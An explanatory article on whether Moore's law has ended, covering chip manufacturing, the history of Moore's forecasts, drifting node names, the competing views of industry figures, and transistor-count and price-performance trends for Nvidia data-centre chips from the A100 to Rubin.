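# Whether Moore's law has ended, and what its slowing means for AI compute

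## What Moore observed, and how chips are made and named

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economical computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who published the first version in 1965 while running research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and who later co-founded Intel. It describes a pace that engineers kept up for decades, at rising expense, and is not a law of physics. People in the industry now disagree about whether that pace continues, partly over facts but largely over which quantity to count.

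### From wafer to packaged chip

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current flows between two of its terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. The voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns that current on or off. Since the output of one transistor can drive the gate of another, designers can wire a few together into a circuit that computes a logical function such as AND, and combine those circuits into adders, multipliers and memory.

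AI chips use many transistors because training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and that work splits easily among thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. With more transistors, a designer can add more of these units and more memory next to them. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, has 80 billion transistors.

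Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon that is now usually 300 millimetres across. The factory builds the circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask onto the film. A chemical bath dissolves part of the film along that pattern. The factory then etches the bare areas or adds material to them, strips the rest of the film and begins the next layer. The transistors lie at the bottom, with many levels of metal wiring above them. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, said that early chips of the modern type needed five masks and that the industry had raised the number to 25 by 2003.

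The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the machine can print, though less strictly than Moore once expected. In 2003 chip makers were already printing lines a quarter as wide as the light's wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). For the finest layers they have since moved to extreme-ultraviolet light, or EUV, with a wavelength of about 13 nanometres. No material is fully transparent to EUV, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses.

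After adding the last layer, the factory tests each die, the rectangle of silicon that holds one complete circuit, by touching fine probes to it. It then saws the wafer apart, mounts the working dies in packages that supply power and connections to the outside, and tests them again. The share of dies that work is called the yield. A single flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely than a small one to contain a flaw. Moore recalled that a one-inch wafer in 1959 had room for about 200 transistors, of which perhaps 10 percent were good. Yield directly affects cost per transistor, the most important figure commercially, which is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working dies.

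### The cheapest chip: Moore's 1965 paper

Integrated circuits, which put several components on one piece of silicon, were hard to sell in the early 1960s. They cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and critics expected almost none of them to work, according to Moore (2006) in *Moore's Law at 40*. At the time, only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked. If eight transistors each work independently with probability 0.2, the whole circuit works with probability 0.2⁸, or about one time in 390,000.

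In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) examined how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same however many components it carries, so putting more on each chip lowers the cost of each component. But every added component can also fail, and past some point the loss from falling yield outweighs the saving. The curve of cost per component against components per chip is therefore U-shaped.

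A simple model (not Moore's own) gives the same shape. Suppose one attempt at a chip costs C whatever the chip contains, and each component has a small chance, 1/N, of a flaw that ruins it. A chip with n components then works with a probability of about e^(−n/N), and the cost per working component is

(C / n) · e^(n/N)

which is lowest at n = N. With C at $10 and N at 50, a component costs $1.22 on a chip of ten, $0.54 on a chip of fifty and $2.73 on a chip of two hundred. If better manufacturing then halves the rate of flaws, N becomes 100, the bottom of the U moves out to a hundred components, and the cost there drops to $0.27.

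Moore tracked that moving minimum. He put it at 50 components in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. He also plotted component counts on a logarithmic scale and found that they lay close to a line that doubled every year, which he extended to 65,000 components in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's online account *1965*, the line ran through just five data points. The paper's forecasts also do not quite agree, since five doublings from 50 would give 1,600 components in 1970 rather than 1,000. In Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), he explained that precision had not mattered to his argument, which was that very complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy components.

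The line also showed the limit of what makers could build, not the typical chip. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, notes that Moore's later version of the graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, because hardly any product of those years came near that limit. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reproduced the graph in two magazine articles in 1977 without that qualification. Mollick suspects, on circumstantial evidence, that the popular idea that the trend was regular and unbroken comes from those articles.

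In his 1965 paper, Moore wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged circuits than to put everything on one chip.

### Two years, and the 18 months Moore never claimed

Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Between 1959 and 1975 the component count of the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make a 640-fold rise. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", by which he meant mostly the removal of wasted space, such as isolation strips between components, room for wiring, and components bigger than they had to be. This cleverness contributed more than six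 of the sixteen doublings, compared with five from finer lines.

Moore thought the gains from clever design were nearly exhausted. Intel was developing a kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), whose elements sat so close together that he thought better packing could give at most another factor of four. With only chip area and line width still improving, he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

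Moore correctly predicted how much the pace would slow, but not when. He expected the CCD memories in Intel's laboratory to sustain the old pace for several more years. They proved useless as memories because alpha particles from the packaging material could wipe out several bits at a time, and the slowdown began immediately. Mollick later fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months.

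The "18 months" that many people still quote came from Moore's Intel colleague David House, an executive there. By Moore's account, House was converting the trend in component counts into one for processor performance, which rose somewhat faster because transistors were getting faster as well as more numerous. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates House's version to around 1975 and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. Moore's plot of Intel processors from 1971 to the early 2000s showed performance doubling about every 20 months. The choice of interval makes a large difference. In ten years, doubling every year multiplies the count by about 1,000, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

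By the 1990s the trend had also become a target. Moore told Scientific American that firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort to do it. The industry drew up shared roadmaps around the trend. This is some reason to be cautious about treating the long run of smooth data as a natural tendency of the technology, because a great many engineers were working to a schedule. Moore put the industry's research spending in 1997 at $20 to $30 billion a year.

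### Why one shrink improved everything

For most of this period, each new generation of manufacturing cut the length and width of everything on the chip to about 0.7 of its former size. Since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, each transistor took up about half the area, and the same wafer held about twice as many.

The saving also depended on the price of finished silicon staying about the same per unit of area. Moore, who liked to compare silicon to real estate, put the price in his 2006 account at around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business, or about 25 cents per square millimetre. At a constant price per area, a transistor that takes up about half the area costs about half as much. If a processed wafer costs 10 percent more in the new generation, the cost per transistor still falls to 54 percent of what it was, but if the wafer doubles in price, the saving disappears.

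Moore put the gap between chip generations at three years historically and two years from the late 1990s. If cost per transistor halves with each generation, it falls 21 percent a year over a three-year gap and 29 percent a year over a two-year gap. This agrees with the annual decline of 20 to 30 percent that James gives for the era in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*.

Smaller transistors also switched faster. Under Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors run at lower voltage, power per unit of area stayed constant, so the extra transistors and speed brought no extra heat. Customers who moved to the next generation got more and better transistors for the same money.

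### How node names lost their meaning

Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it with a length, such as 90nm or 7nm. The length once referred to a feature on the chip, but sources disagree about which one. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* gives the length of the transistor's gate. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast quoted by EDACafe (2020), gives the half-pitch of the tightest metal layer, meaning half the distance from one wire to the next. The two lengths were nearly equal for a long time, so it hardly mattered which one the name referred to.

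Node names and gate lengths diverged in the 1990s. Below about 500nm, gates shrank faster than the names did, as the industry site SemiWiki shows, and below about 130nm they shrank more slowly. According to the roadmap, marketing pressure for smaller numbers led some companies to base names on the average of the half-pitch and the gate length, and later on the gate length alone. Eventually each new name was simply 70 percent of the previous one. Starting from 7, multiplying repeatedly by 0.7 gives 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4, which companies sell as 5, 3 and 2.

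Intel's 22nm node, introduced in 2011, had gates 26 nanometres long and a half-pitch of 40 nanometres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. Intel's Mark Bohr admitted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law* that he could not point to any one dimension on a 32nm chip that measured 32 nanometres. The most advanced chips of 2020, which their makers called 5nm, had a tightest metal pitch of 36 nanometres. Under the old rule of naming a node after its half-pitch, they were 18nm chips, as the roadmap's editors insisted.

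Density kept rising while the names drifted, partly because engineers found ways to pack transistors closer without shortening the gate. But nobody can compute a gain in density from two node names. Names also don't match across companies. WikiChip rates Intel's 10nm process as comparable to the 7nm processes of the foundries, the firms that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Intel has since renamed its processes to bring them into line. *The Node Is Nonsense* describes two better measures, both of which limit the area of a logic transistor: the smallest distance from one gate to the next, and the smallest distance from one wire to the next. Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, is an even more direct measure.

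The names are still used as labels for generations. The current debate over Moore's law is mostly about the generations listed below, from the foundry TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

| Class | Process | Volume production began |
|---|---|---|
| 7nm | TSMC N7 | 2018 |
| 5nm | TSMC N5 | 2020 |
| 3nm | Samsung 3GAE, TSMC N3 | 2022 |
| 2nm | TSMC N2, Samsung SF2 | 2025 |
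| 2nm | Intel 18A | 2025 |

"18A" stands for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometres, but like the other names, it is not a measurement. Foundries also sell refined versions of a process under a smaller number. TSMC's N4 is an improved N5, and the version of N4 that Nvidia used for the H100 belongs to the 5nm class.

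## Three positions: ended, continuing, replaced

People who call Moore's law dead and people who defend it agree that 2nm-class processes fit more transistors into a square millimetre than 5nm-class ones, but they disagree about whether that is enough for the law to still hold. Some say it ended when transistors stopped getting cheaper. Others say it continues more slowly. A third group thinks the question is no longer important, because engineers now get their largest gains from packaging, chip design and software. The groups overlap. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says both that the old law is dead and that his company has something better.

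### Ended: smaller transistors no longer cost less

Huang made the best-known statement of this view in September 2022, while discussing the prices of a new line of graphics cards. He told reporters that wafers had become "a ton more expensive", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing ‘of the past’, says Nvidia CEO*. He said the days of getting twice the performance at the same cost, or the same performance at half the cost, every year and a half were "completely over". The trend he described is roughly David House's version of the law, which concerns performance and goes further than Moore's own. But Huang blamed the cost of wafers, and cost was central to Moore's 1965 paper.

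Huang gave details in an interview for HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead* (2022). Nvidia had just moved its graphics chips from Samsung's 8N process to TSMC's 4N, the version of N4 that it also used for the H100. Huang put the gain from the new process at about 15 percent and said the cost had risen by more. He did not say whether the 15 percent was speed, density or energy efficiency, so the figure is hard to check. He described a curve of transistor density against cost that had climbed for decades, then "turned down" from around the 7nm node instead of flattening. He blamed the growing number of manufacturing steps. The factory completes about one step a day, so a wafer now takes around four months.

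Huang still held this view on 21 October 2026, when he told a company conference in Berlin that Moore's law had basically reached its end, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 in *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026).

G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, which studies chips and sells its findings to the industry, championed Moore's law for more than forty years before declaring it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025). He thinks most people get the definition wrong. In his view, Moore was describing a cycle of supply and demand in which cheaper transistors would create new uses for transistors, and those uses would pay for the next round of shrinking. Hutcheson thinks this cycle stopped working because wafer cost per unit of area now rises faster than transistor density.

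Suppose a new node raises density by 20 percent and leaves yield unchanged. If the wafer costs 10 percent more, each transistor costs 1.10/1.20, or about 92 percent, of what it did before. If the wafer costs 30 percent more, each transistor costs 1.30/1.20, or about 108 percent of the old cost, even though it is smaller. Hutcheson says that shrinking transistors no longer drives down cost, and that chip makers now do it to make chips more valuable.

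In their 2018 Turing lecture, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson argued that Dennard scaling had ended and Moore's law was fading. They concluded that the best remaining route to large gains was hardware specialised for particular kinds of work.

The argument that Huang and Hutcheson share goes like this:

1. Moore's law is a claim about economical chips. It holds only while transistors get cheaper as they get more numerous.
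2. Since about the 7nm node, the cost of a square millimetre of wafer has risen at least as fast as the number of working transistors on it.
3. So transistors have stopped getting cheaper, and the law has ended, even if they go on shrinking.

A clear fall in cost per transistor over several successive nodes, measured after yields had settled, would refute the claim about wafers. Huang's evidence also doesn't fully support that claim, because Nvidia sees the price TSMC charges, not what TSMC spends. If the price rose because few firms can make such chips, competition could bring it down again, whereas a rise caused by extra manufacturing steps would last. Huang told HotHardware that TSMC was not taking more profit, but a customer can't easily know that.

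### Continuing: each node still holds more

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, answered Huang about a week later by calling the law "alive and well", as GamesBeat noted. He had already said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2022 that Intel aspired to go from 100 billion transistors on a package to a trillion by 2030.

In December of that year Intel (2022) described research that might get it there. The research included hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies with direct copper connections, in this case three micrometres apart. Intel claimed this came close to the connection density inside a single chip. The research also included a transistor channel three atoms thick, made of a material other than silicon, and Intel had built memory elements that could sit above the transistors instead of beside them. GamesBeat reported that the company expected such advances to be five to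 ten years away.

The target is slower than the two-year pace. A tenfold rise in eight years means a doubling about every 2.4 years, while doubling every two years would give 1.6 trillion. Gelsinger later gave up the two-year pace himself. Asked about the law after a talk at MIT, he said that its golden era was over and that the industry was "probably doubling effectively closer to every three years", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. He had earlier claimed that Intel could beat the original pace until at least 2031.

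At a doubling every three years, 100 billion transistors in 2022 become about 635 billion by 2030, and reaching a trillion would take another factor of 1.6. Tom's Hardware takes the three-year figure to refer to manufacturing processes alone, with stacked dies making up the difference. Gelsinger admitted that a modern factory now cost about $20 billion, up from $10 billion seven or eight years earlier. He still expected progress to continue "until the periodic table is exhausted".

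TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead*, a 2019 blog post, defends the law on narrower grounds. It argues that the law is about density and that critics confuse it with faster chips. Clock speeds had stopped climbing steeply in the 2000s, and performance gains had since come mainly from better designs and more transistors working in parallel. According to the post, density matters because a chip's cost is proportional to its area. That is true within one node, but between nodes it holds only if the price per square millimetre stays constant, and Hutcheson says it doesn't.

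Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in a 2025 interview that each step from 5nm to 3nm, 2nm and the coming A14 process brings gains of roughly 20 percent in density, 30 percent in power efficiency and 15 percent in performance (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*). TSMC plans to make A14 in volume in 2028, and Zhang expected the trend to continue beyond it.

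This trend is much weaker than the one Moore described. Three steps of 20 percent between 2020, when N5 entered production, and 2028 would raise density 1.7-fold, a rate at which density takes about ten years to double. Doubling every two years would raise it 16-fold over the same period.

Zhang's better argument was about customer demand. TSMC expected to receive more finished designs for N2 in its first two years than it had for N5 or N3, even though N2 forces designers to rework many of their existing circuit blocks. Zhang attributed this demand to the cost of electricity, which he called the largest single cost of a data centre. A newer chip that does the same work with less power can save its buyer money overall, even if each transistor costs more. Zhang and Hutcheson both think customers still want smaller transistors for what the chips can do, but Hutcheson refuses to call this Moore's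 law.

Much of the disagreement over whether Moore's law has ended is about wording. TechSpot presented AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, as disputing Huang's repeated claims that the law is dead, but the two largely share the same premises. Papermaster expected six to eight more years of better transistors, "but they're more expensive", as TechPowerUp quoted him, and AMD no longer expected density to double every 18 to 24 months at the same cost.

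At imec, a Belgian research centre that works on future manufacturing methods with the industry, the official answer is almost as mixed. imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* concedes that the law in its classic sense may be near its end and that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper. It then sets out ways to go on:

- High-NA EUV, a newer version of EUV with sharper optics.
- Gate-all-around transistors, whose gate surrounds the channel on every side and so controls it better.
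- Several layers of transistors on top of one another, which raise density without shrinking anything.

TSMC's plans overlap with these. Its *2026 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM)* (2026) names the CFET, which stacks the two complementary types of transistor, as a possible source of further scaling.

The case for continuation is that Moore's law concerns how many transistors fit on a chip, that every recent node has fitted more, and that engineers have identified specific ways to fit still more. A new node that didn't increase density across a whole chip would be strong evidence against this view, and so would long delays to processes such as A14.

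But the defenders also need to name a doubling period. Anything that grows at a steady percentage eventually doubles, so a law with no fixed period could be consistent with almost any slowdown. Gelsinger and Zhang have in effect abandoned the two-year period for manufacturing processes. A three-year period can be tested against the density figures, and Zhang's own figure of 20 percent per generation falls well short of that pace.

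### Replaced: better systems instead of smaller transistors

Zhang had been blunter a year earlier, in the interview that gave Shilov's *I don't care if Moore's Law is alive or dead* its title. He said the law's status didn't matter to him as long as the technology keeps scaling. He objected to observers who define the law by two-dimensional shrinking alone, arguing that the industry keeps finding ways to fit more functions into a small space and that performance and energy efficiency keep rising. As an example of what TSMC's methods allow, Shilov cites AMD's MI300 chips, which combine several dies side by side and on top of one another.

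Intel was moving in the same direction. At the Hot Chips talk where he set the trillion-transistor target, Gelsinger said the industry would have to stop trying to fit everything on one chip and think about what it could fit into one package, according to Electronic Design's *Plotting Out a Path to the Trillion Transistor Era* (2022).

Huang goes further and includes the whole computer, the network and the software. In the 2022 interview he said that Nvidia had got around the weak gain from manufacturing through "architecture". His example was DLSS 3, a feature that uses a neural network to fill in seven of every eight pixels on the screen. Because the graphics processor computes only the eighth in the ordinary way, Huang claimed an eightfold rise in throughput. Part of the work had moved to a supercomputer that trained the network in advance. Huang said that a filled-in pixel looked better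 than a computed one, but whether it is worth as much is a matter of taste.

By 2026 Huang's claims had become much larger. Speaking at Stanford, he said that Nvidia had raised computing power on some AI workloads about a millionfold in ten years, according to *黃仁勳揭AI新時代藍圖*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. That is about one doubling every six months, whereas doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold gain. He credited "co-design", in which engineers fit algorithms, compilers, chips and networks to the same job. The site notes that the millionfold figure describes complete systems, not a single graphics processor. Huang also claimed a roughly 50-fold gain over the previous generation for a system that joins 72 processors. Neither figure comes with a price, so we can't tell from them how much more computing a dollar bought.

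Journalists call this kind of progress "Huang's law". Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Claims That Moore's Law Is Now Dead* uses the name, for instance. Christopher Mims, in the Wall Street Journal in 2020, took it to mean that AI chips more than double in performance every two years, but no single definition has become standard. In March 2026 Huang said only that his new generation's gain was far above what Moore's law would suggest, according to Exame's *Nvidia quer ser a fábrica da era da IA* (2026).

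Huawei has proposed time as the quantity to improve. On 25 May 2026 He Tingbo, who heads the Chinese company's semiconductor business, gave a keynote in Shanghai on what Huawei (2026) calls the Tau Scaling Law. She starts from the case for "ended": according to her *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, cost per transistor at the most advanced nodes is no longer falling, and designing one leading-edge chip can cost more than a billion dollars. She then argues that people wanted small transistors largely because signals take less time to cross short distances, so engineers should aim to reduce that time directly.

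The time constant τ (tau) equals RC, where R is the resistance along a signal's path and C is its capacitance, the charge the path must take up per volt. It measures how long a voltage takes to get most of the way to its new value. With a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of one femtofarad, τ is a trillionth of a second. In a plain wire, R and C both grow with length, so a wire half as long has about a quarter of the delay. Engineers can therefore speed up a circuit by moving its parts closer together, without making any of them smaller.

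Huawei applies the idea at four levels:

- In the device, it reduces the resistance and unwanted capacitance of transistors and wires.
- In the circuit, it shortens the critical wires by arranging logic on two layers, a method that it calls LogicFolding.
- On the chip, it designs software and hardware together so that tasks finish sooner.
- Across a large system, it cuts the delay in communication between processors.

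Huawei says it has brought 381 chips into mass production on this principle in six years. That is weaker support than it sounds, because the company announced the principle only after making the chips. Its forecasts are easier to check. LogicFolding is due to appear first in phone chips in autumn 2026, and He Tingbo said it would raise their density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre in one step, according to Lin in *Huawei proposes “Tau scaling law” to extend chip advances beyond Moore's law*. Since the chips have two layers, this figure presumably counts the transistors in both layers above each square millimetre of the chip's footprint. Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031. Lin notes that this doesn't mean manufacturing at 1.4nm, and that TSMC plans to begin production of its own 1.4nm-class process in 2028.

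Outsiders were not very impressed. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Huang called the stacking "a very good technology" but said TSMC had had it for ten years. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Jensen Huang Calls Huawei's Tau Scaling Law a Breakthrough* (2026) reported that he considered it a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2026) described it as advanced packaging under a new brand. He wrote that engineers had known for five decades that they could put logic on top of logic, but had seldom done it because of cost and heat. He compared Moore's law to dividing a ranch into ever smaller building lots, and stacking to putting up apartment blocks. In his view, Moore's law had mostly stopped before the stacking began.

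The strongest form of the argument for "replaced" is that people who buy AI chips want more computation per dollar and per unit of energy, and don't care how many transistors provide it. Packaging, specialised design and software have lately contributed more to this than smaller transistors have, and engineers can keep finding such gains. On this view, a rule about transistor counts is no longer the right guide to progress.

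Evidence that most of the recent gains came from smaller transistors would undermine this view, as would evidence that the gains came from improvements engineers can make only once.

History gives some reason to worry about the second. In 1975, Moore forecast a slowdown because he thought clever design could contribute little more. In his account, clever design was part of the trend from the start, which also blurs the line between the old law and its supposed successors.

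### What the speakers have to sell

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in one answer. Huang has declared the law dead several times since 2017, and TechSpot observed that he usually did so when customers asked why graphics cards kept getting more expensive. If shrinking transistors no longer helps, buyers also have more reason to pay for Nvidia's designs and complete systems. He gave the Berlin speech at one of Nvidia's conferences, which the company holds partly to drum up business, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang pitches Europe to adopt AI in all industries* (2026).

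Gelsinger had bet tens of billions of dollars on new factories, which would be a poor investment if new nodes brought no benefit. TSMC sells both new nodes and advanced packaging, so Zhang doesn't need to care about the label. Research on future processes is imec's business. US and allied export controls restrict Huawei's access to the most advanced tools, and He Tingbo said that geometric scaling "plateaued for us six years ago", according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era*. Huawei naturally prefers a measure on which it can still advance.

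These motives are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false. The people with the most to gain also tend to know the most, because they buy the wafers and run the factories. Their interests also don't predict their positions very well. AMD and Nvidia both design graphics processors and have TSMC make advanced chips for them, yet their executives gave opposite verdicts on Moore's law in the same season of 2022.

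Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Gelsinger said that doubling now takes three years and that factories cost twice as much, though he had strong reasons not to. Papermaster was arguing that the law still held when he admitted that better transistors cost more. Hutcheson has less at stake than the manufacturers do, and he was retracting a view he had advocated for forty years.

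### The cruxes

The three positions differ on five questions. One of these, which quantity to measure, is a matter of definition. Evidence can settle the other four, at least in part.

1. Which quantity counts? Hutcheson uses cost per transistor, TSMC's blog post uses density, and Gelsinger counts the transistors in a package. Huang judges by performance and He Tingbo by signal delay. No measurement can show which of them is right, but each speaker should keep to one quantity. It would be cheating to defend the law with density, and then with packages once density slows. Hutcheson and TSMC could both be correct, since transistors can get smaller and dearer at the same time.

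2. Does density still rise, and how fast? Any rise at all is enough for the loosest version of "continuing". Moore's version needs a doubling every two years. The answer can also differ between the parts of a chip, because logic and on-chip memory need not shrink at the same rate.

3. Does cost per transistor still fall? This decides the matter between Hutcheson and anyone who takes the 1965 paper as the definition. It depends on wafer cost, density and yield together, and also on timing, because a new process usually yields fewer working dies at first than it does later.

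4. Does power allow the transistors to be used? Suppose that density rises by 20 percent and each transistor needs 30 percent less power at the same speed. Power per square millimetre then falls to 1.20 × 0.70, or 84 percent of what it was. If designers instead spend the whole saving on higher speed, it rises by 20 percent. Extra transistors are worth little if the chip has to leave them idle to avoid overheating.

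5. Can engineers repeat the gains from packaging and design? A second layer of logic can roughly double footprint density. The next doubling takes four layers, and five doublings after the second layer would take 64. Somebody has to manufacture and pay for each layer, and heat from the inner ones has to get out through the rest. Specialised design has a similar difficulty, because engineers can remove a given piece of wasted work only once. The case for "replaced" depends on a steady supply of new ideas, where the old law for decades mostly needed the next shrink.

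## The definitions in use, scored on the same chips

Nvidia's leading data-centre chip had 54 billion transistors in 2020 and has 336 billion in 2026. That is close to Moore's two-year pace if one counts everything that works as one processor, and far behind it if one counts a single piece of silicon. People who call the law alive and people who call it dead can therefore cite the same chip. They usually have one of five quantities in mind:

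- Transistors per die: the number on one piece of silicon.
- Transistors per package: the number on all the processor dies that share a package and work as one chip.
- Transistor density: the number per square millimetre of silicon.
- Cost per transistor: what each transistor on a working die costs to make.
- Computing performance per dollar: operations per second divided by the price of the hardware.

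For decades it hardly mattered which definition of Moore's law people used. A package normally held one processor die, so the transistor counts per die and per package were the same, and each shrink in transistor size improved density, cost and speed together.

### The versions Moore stated

Moore's 1965 forecast is close to transistors per die, but it was for the chip size with the lowest cost per component, so a record-breaking but very expensive die would not have counted. He also forecast the cost per component. His 1975 paper tracked the most complex chips, which is closer to a simple count of transistors per die.

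In 1965, Moore estimated that existing techniques could fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so the 65,000 he expected by 1975 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. That is roughly 390 per square millimetre, compared with 66 million on Nvidia's 2020 chip. He used the density figure to show that his forecast was feasible and did not project a trend in density. The versions of the law based on package count and performance per dollar came from other people.

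According to Hutcheson in *Moore's Law broken?*, Moore later came to think density and cost were more important than the number of transistors on a chip. In the 1990s, Moore said he believed the law would fail if the cost of silicon per unit of area rose by more than 30 percent, presumably from one generation to the next.

This condition is stricter than it looks. If density doubles while silicon gets 30 percent more expensive, each transistor costs 1.30/2, or 65 percent, of what it did before. Over two years, that is a fall of about 19 percent a year, just below the 20 to 30 percent the industry was used to. Perhaps Moore thought the cycle of cheaper chips and new demand would stall well before costs stopped falling, though that is a guess from the arithmetic.

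Hutcheson uses inflation to illustrate why he thinks the law is now broken. At 4 percent a year, prices rise 8.2 percent in two years. If density rises only 7 percent in that time, each transistor costs about 1 percent more. After adjusting for inflation, however, silicon costs the same as before and each transistor is 6.5 percent cheaper. His case therefore depends on chip-making costs rising faster than general prices.

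Some versions of Moore's law can't be tested because they specify no unit or rate. Hutcheson quotes Carver Mead, who coined the term, describing the law as a matter of people's belief in the future and their willingness to work for it. Hutcheson's own "new Moore's Law" of more valuable chips is another such version.

### From A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's data-centre chips are a convenient test because TSMC makes all of them and their dies have stayed close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Die area therefore hardly changes between the generations below.

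| Chip | Year announced | TSMC process | Processor dies | Transistors per package (billions) | Transistors per die (billions) | Density of the die (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | N7 | 1 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N | 1 | 80 | 80 | 98 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4NP | 2 | 208 | 104 | at least 121 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3nm class | 2 | 336 | 168 | at least 196 |

Nvidia gives the A100's transistor count and its die area of 826 square millimetres. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists the H100's die at 814 square millimetres. The B200 has 208 billion transistors on two dies of 104 billion each, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies at the reticle limit, or 168 billion per die if they are split equally.

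Nvidia has not published the areas of the two newer dies. Readly (2024) puts the largest printable die at around 858 square millimetres, and the table's minimum densities are each die's transistor count divided by that area. If Rubin's dies measure about 800 square millimetres, as HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) estimates, their density is 210 million transistors per square millimetre.

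From the A100 to Rubin, the transistor count per package rose 6.2-fold in six years, doubling about every 2.3 years. The count per die rose 3.1-fold, doubling every 3.7 years. Moore's two-year pace would have produced an eightfold rise, to 434 billion transistors. The Rubin package has 77 percent of that, and a single Rubin die has 39 percent. Moving either launch date by half a year would change the doubling times by only 0.2 to 0.3 years.

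The two results differ only because Nvidia put a second die in the B200 package. From the H100 to the B200, the transistor count rose 30 percent per die and 160 percent per package.

The starting year also matters, because the A100 came just after a large jump. Its predecessor, the V100 of 2017, had 21.1 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. Measured from the V100, the count per die doubles every 3.0 years and the count per package still doubles about every 2.3. The count per die misses Moore's pace from either start, but by more when measured from 2020.

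Since the V100, Nvidia has also had almost no room to add transistors by enlarging the die. In 1975 Moore credited larger chips with a factor of 20 in the growth of components per chip. The V100 had 38 percent more transistors than the P100 of 2016, nearly all because Nvidia enlarged the die from 610 to 815 square millimetres.

The density of these dies roughly tripled between 2020 and 2026, doubling every 3.6 to 3.8 years. But die density depends on the chip's design as well as the manufacturing process. The B200's dies are at least 23 percent denser than the H100's, even though both chips use 5nm-class processes. Arithmetic circuits, memory and external connections have different densities, so a designer can change the average by changing the mix. Judging density fairly requires measurements of the processes themselves, and judging cost per transistor requires wafer prices and yields.

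### Performance per dollar

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. But launch prices rose by about 15 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41 percent a year, doubling about every 2.0 years, which happens to match Moore's pace. For the more precise 32-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years.

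The price data are weak. Nvidia usually doesn't announce official prices for such chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so the researchers had launch prices for only 68 of the 102 chips. They also used theoretical peak speeds, which real workloads seldom reach. They compare their result with one from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch found that performance per dollar grew 30 percent a year across a wider range of hardware, which means it doubled about every 2.6 years.

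This definition also needs a fixed number format. In 2024 Nvidia presented a version of Huang's law with a thousandfold gain in eight years. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, it compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200, and the B200 figure relies on a shortcut that skips zeros. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the change from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four. The shortcut accounts for another factor of two, which leaves a gain of about 130-fold. That is still much faster than Moore's law, but it doesn't take the price of the chips into account.

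| Definition | Did Moore state it? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
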